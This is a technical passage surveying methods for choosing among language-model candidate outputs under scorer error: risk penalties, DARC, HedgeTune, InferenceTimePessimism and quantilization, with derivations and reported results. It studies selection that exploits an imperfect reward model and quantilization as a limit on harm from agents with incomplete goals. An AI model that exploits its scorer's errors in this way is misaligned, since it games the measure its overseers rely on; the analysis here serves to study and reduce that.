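Choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound limits regret. Let w be the total amount that the bound subtracts from the best candidate's average, and suppose that matching upper bounds also hold. The chosen candidate's true quality is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the best candidate's lower bound, which is at least the best candidate's true quality minus 2w. Regret is therefore at most 2w. This limit does not depend on noise in the other candidates' ratings, and it depends on their number only through the logarithm.

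With few ratings, the guarantee is uninformative. For five candidates with five ratings each on a scale from 0 to 10, the inequality subtracts 1.46σ̂ and then a last term of 31 points, which is more than the whole scale. Reducing that term to one point would take about 125 ratings per candidate. The ranking is still usable, and Zou and colleagues use the bound to justify the form of the penalty, whose weight the builder tunes on held-out data. If candidates have different numbers of ratings, the last term differs between them and has to stay in the formula.

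The bound covers only uncertainty about the average, so λ shrinks towards zero as n grows, even for an answer that half of users love and half hate. Avoiding such answers requires a penalty that remains when the average is known exactly.

### Worst cases over nearby distributions

Future users may differ from the people who rated the candidates. A cautious builder can therefore score each candidate by its average quality under Q, the worst distribution that is reasonably close to the estimated quality distribution P. Different definitions of "close" give different scoring rules.

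Zou and colleagues first measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence and choose Q to minimize

E_Q[R] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P).

The second term is a penalty for moving Q away from P. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q proportional to P·exp(−βR), which shifts probability towards outcomes with low R. Let Z = E_P[exp(−βR)], so that ln(Q/P) = −βR − ln Z. Substituting this into the formula cancels the terms in R and leaves −(1/β) ln Z, the entropic value.

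If an option has an even chance of quality 0 or 10 and β is 0.5, the worst Q puts 99.3 percent of the weight on 0, which lowers the average to 0.07. Adding the penalty of 1.31 for this shift gives an entropic value of about 1.4.

The same ranking follows from expected utility. Suppose the builder's utility for quality x is −exp(−βx), which gives the same aversion to risk at every level of quality. The entropic value is then the guaranteed quality with the same expected utility as the uncertain one. For small β, it is approximately μ − βσ²/2. This formula is exact for normal distributions, so the variance penalty with λ = β/2 is the entropic rule when outcomes are normal. As β grows, the entropic value approaches the lowest outcome. With n equally weighted samples, it lies between the lowest sample and ln(n)/β above it.

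Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to every entropic value, so the ranking doesn't change. Zou and colleagues consider this useful because a reward model's scores often have no fixed zero or scale. But the ranking still depends on the scale. Multiplying all scores by 10 has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying β by 10, so a builder has to choose β separately for each scorer or standardize the scores first.

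Measuring closeness by the χ² divergence gives the standard-deviation penalty. Let g be the relative change in weight, Q/P − 1, and require the average of g² under P to be at most ρ. The average under Q is then

E_Q[R] = μ + E_P[g(R − μ)] ≥ μ − √ρ·σ,

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Equality requires g = −√ρ(R − μ)/σ. For outcomes far above the mean, this g can fall below −1, which would mean a negative weight. The formula is therefore exact only if no outcome exceeds μ + σ/√ρ. Otherwise it understates the true worst case.

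CVaR fits the same scheme. It is the lowest average that a reweighting can produce when no outcome's weight may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. To estimate it from n samples, Zou and colleagues average the lowest αn scores, with αn rounded up to a whole number. With nine samples and α = 0.1, that is just the lowest score, so at this α CVaR differs from a worst-case rule only with more samples.

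### When a penalty picks the dominated option

One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given level of quality and more likely to exceed some levels. An even chance of 0 or 10 dominates a sure 0 because it never turns out worse. But the gamble has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives it a score of 5 − 0.5 × 25 = −7.5, which wrongly ranks it below the sure 0. The entropic value with β = 0.5 ranks them correctly, at about 1.4 for the gamble and 0 for the sure option. CVaR over the worst tenth is 0 for both, and the mean can break the tie.

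The standard-deviation penalty has the same fault. It gives the gamble a score of 5 − 5λ, so any λ above 1 leads to the wrong choice. If the chance of getting 10 is only 10 percent, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so any λ above one third causes the same error. For any positive λ, the error occurs if the chance of a gain is small enough.

The negative weights in the χ² derivation cause this. For the even gamble, the reweighting is valid only while √ρ is at most 1. Above 1, the true worst case is 0 but the formula gives a negative number, and the wrong choices begin. The formula understates the worst case more for some candidates than for others, which can change their order, though Zou and colleagues regard the gap as harmless because the formula never overstates the worst case. A builder can avoid the problem by computing the worst case numerically with weights that cannot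 be negative.

Finance researchers have studied this objection for decades. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) lists the variance among measures that are not monotone, meaning that risk can increase even when every outcome improves. CVaR has the much stronger property that every risk-averse decision-maker accepts one option over another exactly when its CVaR is at least as high for every fraction α, an ordering called second-order stochastic dominance. A single quantile, such as the 10th percentile, respects first-order dominance but not second-order dominance, according to *Efficient frontiers for portfolios under SSD and law-invariant risk measures* (2022). *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) tests rules of the form "mean minus a multiple of risk" by checking whether, for a given multiple, their rankings ever contradict second-order dominance.

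Adding skewness or further moments to the formula won't give a general test for dominance. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) cites a proof that no set of conditions on a fixed number of moments can establish that one option dominates another.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) partly supports ranking by mean and variance. It considers options whose outcomes combine with other, unrelated risks. If two options have equal means, one can choose independent noise such that, after adding it to both, the option with the lower variance is better for every risk-averse decision-maker. This supports using variance to separate candidates of equal average quality. It does not support picking the sure 0, because the means differ in that case and the paper's result for unequal means favours the option with the higher mean.

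The objection matters most when R describes outcomes or users' reactions. When σ measures only the scorer's error, the builder is estimating a single number, and users don't experience the spread. The weights of 2 or 3 needed in the 100-candidate example are reasonable for that estimate, but they would reject many options that can only do good if applied to the spread of a candidate's actual outcomes.

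### Caps on risk and near ties

A cap is the natural rule when someone has already decided how much risk is acceptable, for example that an agent's action may fail in at most 1 percent of simulated runs. A penalty cannot always reproduce a cap's choice. Suppose candidates A, B and C have qualities 1, 1.4 and 2 and risks 0, 1 and 2. A cap of 1 selects B. Under a penalty of λ per unit of risk, B beats A only if λ is below 0.4 and beats C only if λ is above 0.6, so no value of λ selects B. Zou and colleagues call the two forms equivalent in their main text, but their appendix proves this only for candidates on the outer edge of a plot of quality against risk.

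Their method, DARC, measures risk by the entropic risk premium, which is the mean minus the entropic value. For the even gamble with β = 0.5 the premium is 3.6. They define four selection rules:

- Return the candidate with the highest entropic value.
- Do the same among candidates whose premium is at most τ.
- Subtract λ times the premium from the entropic value and return the highest result.
- Collect the candidates whose entropic value is within ε of the highest, and return the one with the smallest standard deviation.

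Three of these rules can again pick a dominated option. Any τ below 3.6 excludes the gamble and leaves the sure 0, as does any penalty weight above 0.38. The near-tie rule is the safest of the three because it loses at most ε of entropic value.

If no candidate meets the cap, DARC ignores the cap and chooses from the full set. This removes the protection when every candidate is risky, so a builder with a firm limit should have the system abstain instead. The published experiments never reach this fallback because they set the cap, τ, to the 25th percentile of the premiums in each candidate set. About a quarter of the candidates always pass, however risky they are, so this τ filters by relative risk. The paper describes the last step in two ways. In the main text, DARC picks the passing candidate with the highest entropic value, while in the appendix it picks the one with the highest mean.

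### What DARC achieved

Zou and colleagues tested DARC on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, two sets of open-ended prompts. Two small open language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each generated 16 candidates per prompt. Most of the experiments used reward-model scores in place of human ratings. A language model rewrote each candidate about eight times without changing its meaning, a reward model scored all the versions, and the spread of those scores stood in for disagreement among users. The settings were β = 1 and ε = 0.25.

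With these proxy scores, the near-tie rule lowered the spread by 16 to 25 percent compared with Best-of-N, while the mean reward fell by only 0.07 to 0.14 points from a starting level of 3.3 to 4.5. Scores in this experiment often varied by several points between rewrites, and with nine scores and β = 1, the entropic value is at most 2.2 points above the lowest score. The method was therefore close to ranking candidates by their lowest-scoring rewrite.

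Five people then rated the selected responses to the MT-Bench prompts from 0 to 10 without knowing which rule had chosen them. The table compares DARC with Best-of-N and five other baselines. Regularized Best-of-N adds the base model's log-likelihood to the score, and DeAL uses the reward model to steer generation token by token. The version of the caution method tested here uses a classifier that detects mismatched or corrupted responses, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the original method. Each cell gives the figure for all prompts, then for the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement. The last column is the average rating over the worst 10% of prompts.

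| Rule | Mean rating | Standard deviation among raters | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7.56, then 7.62 | 0.67, then 1.00 | 6.73, then 6.10 |
| HedgeTune | 7.79, then 7.83 | 0.63, then 0.87 | 7.12, then 6.81 |
| Caution (classifier version) | 7.82, then 7.81 | 0.61, then 0.85 | 7.15, then 6.94 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.73, then 7.88 | 0.64, then 0.84 | 7.19, then 7.25 |
| Regularized Best-of-N | 7.71, then 7.95 | 0.62, then 0.81 | 7.26, then 7.29 |
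| DeAL | 7.83, then 7.99 | 0.72, then 1.13 | 7.08, then 7.33 |
| DARC, entropic value | 7.84, then 8.18 | 0.60, then 0.74 | 7.36, then 7.43 |
| DARC, cap | 7.83, then 8.11 | 0.58, then 0.65 | 7.46, then 7.35 |
| DARC, near ties | 8.08, then 8.34 | 0.55, then 0.65 | 7.62, then 7.60 |

The near-tie rule did best on every measure, though it tied with the cap on one. Its higher mean rating is surprising for a risk-averse rule. No rule could have beaten Best-of-N's mean if Best-of-N had known the true average ratings. The 0.52-point gain therefore suggests that the reward model misranked candidates, and that responses whose scores change little under rewording are less likely to be overrated. A later experiment in the paper reports identical figures for selection by rewrites, which indicates that the human ratings played no part in the selection. On this reading, much of DARC's benefit comes from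 reducing the scorer's errors rather than from avoiding disagreement among users.

Zou and colleagues sorted 500 prompts into five equal groups by how much raters disagreed about the Best-of-N response. The near-tie rule's advantage in mean rating rose from 0.13 points in the group with the least disagreement to 1.04 in the group with the most, where it won 51 comparisons, tied 45 and lost 4. Part of this trend may be an artefact of the sorting. When the average rating is near 8 out of 10, a wide spread usually means that someone gave a low rating, so the high-disagreement group contains many prompts on which Best-of-N did badly.

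A smaller experiment compared the ranking formulas more directly, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and AlpacaEval prompts. All the figures are reward-model scores.

| Rule | Mean reward | Spread across rewrites | Worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 6.31 | 3.14 | 5.11 |
| CVaR | 5.73 | 3.01 | 5.16 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 5.81 | 2.83 | 5.23 |
| DARC, entropic value | 5.92 | 2.73 | 5.38 |
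| DARC, cap | 6.11 | 2.71 | 5.43 |
| DARC, near ties | 6.18 | 2.53 | 5.51 |

Here the cautious rules lowered mean reward, by amounts ranging from 0.13 points for near ties to 0.58 for CVaR. CVaR probably did poorly because, with so few scores, it relies on a single one.

DARC can also combine several reward models. It standardizes each model's scores within a prompt, computes an entropic value for each model, and combines these values using the entropic formula with a second parameter, γ. A small γ gives roughly the average of the values and a large γ gives the lowest, so γ makes the worst-member rule adjustable. With three reward models, the near-tie rule beat Best-of-N on 296 of 500 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36. This is weaker evidence than the human ratings because the same three models both selected and judged the outputs.

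The proxy is a rough measure of human disagreement. Its rank correlation with the spread of human ratings was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for mean reward and length. It was wrong on a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, where raters agreed almost perfectly but the reward model's scores changed sharply with formatting. It also failed to flag the disagreement among raters over a probability answer that stopped before the final number. Rewrites that keep a feature such as excessive length cannot show that the scorer overrates it. When half of the rewrites removed padding, flattery and rigid formatting, the worst-tenth rating on a set of prompts chosen to expose such flaws rose from 6.87 to 7.35. The overall mean fell from 8.08 to 7.96.

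Several of the published numbers are inconsistent. The near-tie rule's average gain is 0.52 points in one analysis of the human ratings and 0.13 in a second. The paper defines its combined score as the mean minus about two standard deviations, but two of the scores for the high-disagreement group are 0.30 higher than that formula gives. DARC still leads after these are corrected, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The reported 2 percent overhead for eight rewrites per candidate also seems to cover only the scoring. Sixteen candidates need 128 rewrites, and generating those with a language model would take far longer.

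### Bland answers and minority preferences

A penalty on disagreement favours answers that nobody dislikes, but these may not be especially useful to anyone. One example in the paper uses a prompt about whether the ATF, the US firearms agency, is a violation against the American people. Best-of-N chose a forceful argument against the agency, rated 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC chose a calmer answer, rated 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The rater who gave the forceful answer a 9 gave the calmer one a 7. The calmer answer also defends the agency as lawful, so the selection changed the position as well as the tone.

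In that case the calmer answer also had the higher average, 7.2 against 5.0 (the paper prints 7.6), so accurate scores alone would have selected it. The choice is harder when the divisive answer has the better average. Suppose 60 percent of users rate an answer 10 and the rest rate it 4, for an average of 7.6, while everyone rates a plainer answer 7. The entropic rule picks the plainer answer once β exceeds about 0.13, which lowers the rating by three points for each user in the majority and raises it by three for each user in the minority. Whether that is right depends on what a rating of 4 means. The trade is easy to defend if a 4 stands for a dangerous error in medical advice, but if it stands for mild boredom, the majority loses a good answer for little reason.

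The standard-deviation penalty can also work against a minority. Suppose everyone rates a plain answer 7, while a second answer gets a 7 from 90 percent of users and a 10 from the rest, perhaps because it includes a detail that specialists need. The second answer has a mean of 7.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9, so the penalty rejects it at any λ above one third, even though no one is worse off with it. This is the dominance problem again. The entropic value always ranks the second answer higher. But with the published settings, the two entropic values are only 0.10 apart, so the near-tie rule, DARC's best performer, treats the answers as tied and returns the plain one.

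The published results do not show how often either effect occurs. Response length hardly changed, which is some evidence against a general drift towards short, empty answers, but Zou and colleagues did not measure blandness or report ratings by group. They average over raters before selecting the worst tenth of prompts, so their worst-tenth figure can improve while the same users remain dissatisfied on every prompt. A panel of five has a 59 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 10 percent of users, in which case no rule can take that group's view into account. If the system knows something relevant about the person asking, it could estimate quality for that kind of user, which would turn some of the disagreement into ordinary differences in quality. Zou and colleagues leave such group-specific risk control to future work.

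## Limiting how strongly selection follows the scorer

The rules in the previous section need an estimate of each candidate's risk, and that estimate may be wrong. A builder can instead limit how far the distribution of selected outputs differs from the base model's. If selection makes no output more than M times as likely as under the base model, any kind of failure becomes at most M times as frequent, including kinds nobody has thought of.

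Best-of-N already has such a limit, with M = N, because it can return an output only if that output is among the N draws. Suppose the base model writes something harmful once in 1,000 responses. Even if the scorer always ranks harmful responses highest, Best-of-N returns one at most 1 percent of the time with N = 10 and 9.5 percent with N = 100.

### Fewer candidates or a softer choice

Generating fewer candidates is the simplest way to limit how strongly selection favours high scores, and it also saves computation. However, it lowers the chance that a good response is among the candidates. Stopping as soon as a score is high enough does not separate these two effects. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, matched the reward of Best-of-N with 15 to 35 percent fewer generations, but their stopping rule relies on the scorer as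 much as Best-of-N does.

Soft Best-of-N has one setting, N, for the number of candidates and another, η, for how strongly selection follows the scorer. It returns each candidate with probability proportional to exp(η × score). When η = 0, every candidate is equally likely, and as η grows, the rule approaches Best-of-N. With η = 1, candidates that score 1, 2 and 3 are returned with probabilities of 9, 24 and 67 percent.

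The exponential form comes from maximizing the average score at a given Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. The optimal distribution is found by multiplying each output's base probability by exp(η × score) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Sampling from this distribution exactly is impractical because choosing each token would require a sum over every possible continuation. Soft Best-of-N approximates it with a finite set of candidates.

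Khalaf and colleagues propose a second approximation, Best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting, μ. The system draws a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates k + 1 candidates, and returns the highest-scoring one. The selected candidate's percentile u then has density (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)). When the scores are percentiles, the method's divergence from the base model is within 0.007 of the smallest possible for the same average score.

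Best-of-Poisson improves only slightly on ordinary Best-of-N, which is already close to the optimum. At N = 10, the divergence of Best-of-N is 1.403, and the smallest possible for the same average percentile is 1.398. The gap is at most about 0.02 for any N. The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is finer control, since μ can take any value while N must be a whole number.

### HedgeTune

The builder still has to choose N, η or μ. HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, searches for the hacking threshold, the setting beyond which average true quality declines:

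1. Collect responses from the base model, with the score and the true quality of each. A stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use can supply the true quality.
2. Replace each score with its percentile u.
3. Estimate how average true quality changes with a small increase in the setting. For Best-of-N this is the average of r(u)·(1/N + ln u)·N·u^(N−1), where r(u) is the true quality at percentile u.
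4. Find the setting at which the estimate is zero, and for Best-of-N round it to a whole number.

For soft Best-of-N, the change is zero when score percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the outputs the rule returns. Up to that point, following the scorer more closely still helps. In the example from the first section, where each draw has a 1 percent chance of being good, HedgeTune would return N = 6, the true optimum.

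The calibration happens only once, but it can need many labels. Whether N = 100 is too large depends mostly on the top-scoring 1 percent of responses, and a sample of 1,000 contains only ten of those. The zero can also be a minimum if quality first falls and then rises. Plotting expected true quality against N is safer and takes no extra data. When M labelled responses to a prompt are sorted by score, Best-of-N selects the i-th from the bottom with probability (i/M)^N − ((i − 1)/M)^N. Averaging the responses' true quality with these probabilities as weights gives the expected true quality for every N.

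Khalaf and colleagues first tested the procedure on 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt. They set the score equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 percent, soft Best-of-N with a tuned η achieved about 10 percent more true reward than Best-of-N at the same N, once N reached about 50. Best-of-N with a smaller, tuned N would probably have recovered much of the difference, since the two rules produce similar distributions.

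They then followed Coste and colleagues' design, using small reward models trained to imitate a larger one and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuning N, μ or η kept it at or near its peak. Where the scorer was misleading from the start, the best η was zero, which means ignoring the scorer. They report these results as curves, so the gains are hard to quantify. The same setting also has to be used for every prompt, and Huang and colleagues point out that the right N for an individual prompt may be impossible to know.

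### What an imperfect scorer allows

Huang and colleagues ask how well any selection rule could do with a given scorer. They treat each input separately and describe it with two numbers. The scorer's average squared error over the base model's responses to that input is ε². The coverage coefficient, C, describes how rarely the base model produces the outputs that the comparator would return:

C = average, over the comparator's outputs, of (comparator's probability ÷ base model's probability).

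A larger C means worse base-model coverage. If the comparator returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model, then C is 1 divided by the base model's chance of being correct. C is therefore 64 for a model that is right once in 64 attempts.

For any selection rule and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a case with scorer error ε² in which regret is at least

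¼·√(C·ε²).

With C = 64 and ε² = 0.01, this is ¼ × 0.8 = 0.2. If the comparator averages 0.9, the rule averages at most 0.7, no matter how many candidates it generates.

The difficult cases are those where the error is concentrated on a few outputs. If the scorer is wrong by 0.8 on one output in 64 and exactly right on the rest, its average squared error is 0.64/64, or 0.01. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether those outputs deserve them. The bound describes the worst case, and a scorer with evenly spread errors will do better.

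For Best-of-N with quality between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times

C·ln(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

provided that N is large enough relative to C. The first term falls as more candidates make a good response likelier, and the second grows as selection reaches further into the scorer's errors. Even with the best N, regret can be of order ε^(2/3), where the best possible rule would achieve order ε. For ε = 0.01, those are 0.046 and 0.01 before constants. Best-of-N does much better if the comparator never multiplies any single output's probability by a large factor. In that case, a well-tuned N comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum.

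### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism to reach the best possible regret up to a constant. It aims for the output distribution that maximizes

average score − β·(C′ − 1)/2,

where C′ is the coverage coefficient with the rule's own output distribution in place of the comparator's. The term (C′ − 1)/2 is a chi-squared divergence. The previous section used one to vary the quality distribution of a single candidate, whereas here it measures how far selection has moved from the base model.

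This penalty suits a scorer with a known average squared error, ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the scorer's error on the selected outputs is at most √(C′·ε²). Keeping C′ small therefore limits how much the selected outputs can be overrated on average, even if nobody knows which ones are overrated.

The solution multiplies each output's base probability by max(0, (score − θ)/β), where θ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm approximates it as follows:

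1. Generate N responses and score them.
2. Find the θ at which max(0, (score − θ)/β) averages 1 over the N responses. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
3. Generate another N responses and go through them in order. Accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible, (highest possible score − θ)/β.
4. Return the first response accepted. If there is none, return one more ordinary sample from the base model.

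For example, if four responses have scores of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 and β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7, because the amounts by which the top two scores exceed it, 0.1 and 0.3, sum to 4 × 0.1. The weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the target probabilities are 0, 0, 25 and 75 percent. Raising β to 0.25 lowers the cutoff to 0.43 and changes the probabilities to 0, 7, 37 and 57 percent. At β = 0.05, all the probability goes to the highest score, as in Best-of-N.

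With enough candidates, regret is at most a constant times

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

The second term is the loss from staying close to the base model, and the third is the loss from following the scorer's errors. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. But with C = 64 and ε² = 0.01, each term is 0.8, so the guarantee is almost uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε² = 0.0001, each term is 0.08, but the required number of candidates is about 9,000 times an unspecified constant.

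Drawing more samples cannot push accuracy below the guaranteed level, because β rather than N controls how closely the rule follows the scorer. As N grows with β fixed, the outputs approach a fixed distribution in which no response is more than about 1/β times as likely as under the base model. Under Best-of-N, the corresponding factor is N, which grows without limit. Huang and colleagues note that accuracy can still fall somewhat if it starts above the guaranteed level.

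A Kullback–Leibler penalty on raw scores is less protective than the chi-squared penalty. Its solution can multiply an output's probability by nearly exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, that is about 22,000, compared with roughly 10 for the chi-squared penalty. Rejection sampling then needs a similarly large number of candidates. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which no choice of β achieves the best regret.

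### Results by task, base model and reward model

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly drew subsets of them. The tasks were GSM8K, 512 problems from the harder MATH set, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Unlike the theory, the experiments used the same samples to find the cutoff and to select a response. The experiments used Best-of-N when no response was accepted.

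The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, first for InferenceTimePessimism with its best β and then for Best-of-N, both with up to 8,192 candidates. The four reward models are listed in order of size, with about 1.4, 2, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

| Base model and task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 0.9, then −5.6 | 5.6, then 4.1 | 12.0, then 12.1 | 12.4, then 13.1 |
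| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −0.7, then −5.6 | 14.3, then 7.6 | 24.5, then 25.4 | 21.1, then 16.2 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 3.4, then 3.3 | 18.4, then 15.4 | 41.5, then 41.7 | 26.7, then 21.7 |
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | 0.3, then −3.1 | 1.3, then 1.2 | 5.4, then 5.7 | 4.8, then 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Small, MMLU | −2.2, then −3.7 | 7.6, then 5.7 | 14.5, then 14.1 | 6.7, then 8.3 |
| Phi-3-Small, MATH | −1.9, then −4.9 | 9.9, then 5.3 | 20.2, then 20.0 | 12.7, then 8.4 |
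| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.2, then −12.1 | 25.4, then 22.5 | 57.3, then 58.3 | 53.2, then 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1.3, then −1.7 | 14.6, then 12.7 | 35.0, then 37.4 | 24.6, then 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 10.3, then −20.1 | 46.2, then 47.5 | 129.6, then 133.1 | 91.4, then 102.1 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | 5.2, then −4.4 | 14.4, then 11.5 | 27.5, then 27.4 | 29.7, then 30.5 |
| Llama-3-3B, MMLU | 16.8, then 16.8 | 21.8, then 20.5 | 46.6, then 44.1 | 46.9, then 52.9 |

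InferenceTimePessimism's advantage over Best-of-N depends more on the reward model than on the task or the base model. With the two smaller reward models, InferenceTimePessimism scored higher in 20 of 22 comparisons and tied in one. With the two larger ones, it scored higher in only 8 of 22. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, especially on MMLU, where the standard errors range from about 5 to 11 points. The clearest gains are on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, where Best-of-N made every base model worse than a single sample and InferenceTimePessimism did not.

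The clearest loss to Best-of-N is for Mistral-7B on GSM8K with ArmoRM, where the gain was 53.2 percent against 63.7 for Best-of-N. ArmoRM was accurate enough for strong selection to help. On one GSM8K prompt that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so a large N was safe. Since a small enough β reproduces Best-of-N, the β values they tested were probably too large for this scorer.

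The comparison also gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because β was tuned and N was not. Huang and colleagues report that Best-of-N with a well-tuned N performs about as well. They attribute this to the tasks, where every answer is either right or wrong, because their theory predicts that Best-of-N is near-optimal in that case. The two rules might differ more when quality is a matter of degree, as with the soundness of a proof. Their small trial with 128 open-ended AlpacaEval prompts was too noisy to show whether they do.

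### Quantilization

Quantilization needs only a base model that rarely causes harm, whereas the chi-squared limit needs an assumption about the scorer's average squared error. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization for software agents whose goals leave out something their operators care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

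A quantilizer ranks the base model's outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. (This q is unrelated to the true quality q in the second section.) With 100 candidates and q = 0.1, the system returns one of the ten highest-scoring candidates, each with probability 10 percent.

If costs are never negative, the expected cost is then at most 1/q times the base model's. When k candidates make up the top fraction, the expected cost is the sum of their costs divided by k. That is at most the sum of all N candidates' costs divided by k, which averages N/k, or 1/q, times the base model's expected cost. The bound does not depend on the scores, so it holds even if the scorer ranks the most harmful candidates first.

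For q = 0.1, the factor is 10. If 0.1 percent of the base model's outputs cause harm, at most 1 percent of the quantilizer's do, whereas Best-of-N with the same 100 candidates can reach 9.5 percent. Best-of-N with ten candidates also has a factor of 10, but its choice averages the 91st percentile of the scores, compared with about the 95th for the quantilizer. No rule with this factor has a higher average percentile than the quantilizer.

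The bound is useful only if the base model's failure rate is low and known. If the base model fails 20 percent of the time, a limit of ten times that rate is 200 percent, which rules out nothing. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the builder needs about 3,000 base-model outputs without a failure, on inputs like those in use. Even then, the limit is 1 percent, which permits ten harmful actions in a thousand.

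The same factor also limits the benefit. If the base model gives a good answer 1 percent of the time, a rule with a factor of 10 can do so at most 10 percent of the time, however accurate the scorer. The actual rate can be much lower. In the independent-draws example, setting q = 0.1 returns a good candidate only 0.8 percent of the time, which is worse than a random choice, because most good candidates score too low to reach the top tenth. The best q is about 0.22, which gives a rate of 3.9 percent.

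Quantilization is easy to implement for a language model because the candidate set is already a sample from the base distribution, though an introductory post, *explained simply quantilizers*, describes the idea as only theoretical so far.

### Regularized Best-of-N

Regularized Best-of-N keeps selection close to the base model by adding a term to each candidate's score. Zou and colleagues tested a version in which the term is the candidate's log-likelihood under the base model. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses a minimum Bayes risk term, which favours candidates that resemble the others in the set. Suppose two candidates score 3.0 and 2.6, and their average similarities to the rest are 0.2 and 0.7. If the term has a weight of 1, their totals are 3.2 and 3.3, so the second candidate is selected.

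*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that the method is impractical even for moderate N because its computation grows with the square of N. A set of 512 candidates has 130,816 pairs, and comparing each pair with a neural network would take a lot of compute. If the similarity is a simple calculation on one stored vector per candidate, the comparisons take little compute relative to generating the 512 responses.

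Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, point out that the original method was a heuristic with no analysis of why it works. They propose a stochastic version with a guarantee for the worst case in the scorer's rewards. The connection between regularization and a worst case is easiest to derive for a Kullback–Leibler penalty. Let p be the distribution of returned outputs, and let Δ(y) be the amount by which the scorer overrates output y. Then

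average score under p − β·KL(p‖base) = lowest average of (score − Δ) under p,

where the minimum is over every Δ for which exp(Δ/β) averages at most 1 under the base model. The worst Δ is β·ln(p/base), so the largest errors fall on the outputs that selection has favoured most. Maximizing the penalized score therefore means choosing the distribution with the best guaranteed quality against all such errors.

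This condition allows large errors only on rare outputs. The scorer can overrate an output with base probability 1 in 1,000 by at most β·ln(1,000), or 3.5 points if β is 0.5. The best distribution usually spreads its probability over several outputs, since a rule that always returns the same output risks the largest error the condition allows on that output.

Each limit in this section protects against a different class of errors, so the choice among them depends on what the builder can measure or assume:

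| What is limited | Errors covered | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any output's probability | Any non-negative cost with a known average under the base model | Quantilization |
| Chi-squared divergence | Any scorer errors with a known average square | InferenceTimePessimism |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Errors for which exp(Δ/β) averages at most 1 | Stochastic regularized Best-of-N |

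Ichihara and colleagues also tried adding a simple term based on sentence length, which outperformed the earlier regularized methods in their experiments. Because reward models often overrate long answers, a length correction is worth testing before anything more elaborate.

### Limits on the distribution or penalties on candidates

*From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author (Adam Block) with the paper by Huang and colleagues, calls their approach too conservative. It argues that a limit on the whole distribution penalizes all unusual responses equally, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them, and so rejects some that are better. It also says that InferenceTimePessimism does not easily outperform Best-of-N with a well-tuned N, as Huang and colleagues also report.

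Strictly, InferenceTimePessimism does not account for how unusual a response is, since it gives the same weight to any two responses with the same score. The underlying complaint is still fair, because such a rule cannot favor a response with a reliable score of 0.8 over one with an unreliable 0.8. In the example with independent draws, Best-of-N, soft Best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and the chi-squared rule return a good candidate between 2.3 and 2.6 percent of the time at their best settings. A penalty of 2.9 standard deviations would succeed about 60 percent of the time with 100 candidates, nearly as often as a good one is present.

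But the penalty does this well only if the builder has accurate estimates of each candidate's noise, without shared errors. The guarantees for distribution-level limits do not need such estimates, but they have other requirements. InferenceTimePessimism needs a β suited to C and ε², which are usually unknown for a new input, and its guarantee can be too weak to rule out much at realistic error levels. Quantilization has the most dependable guarantee because the builder can measure the base model's failure rate directly.

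The two papers' main results do not settle the matter. The caution experiments used up to 512 candidates and reported accuracy, while Huang and colleagues used up to 8,192 and reported gains over the base model. Caution also has no general guarantee outside its simplified linear model.

The base model's success rate is a good guide to which approach to use. If the model gives a good answer half the time, letting selection double an answer's probability is in principle enough to reach the best possible result, so a strict limit sacrifices little performance. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, any limit strict enough to contain rare failures also prevents reliable success, and the builder needs either a better scorer or trustworthy estimates of each candidate's risk.

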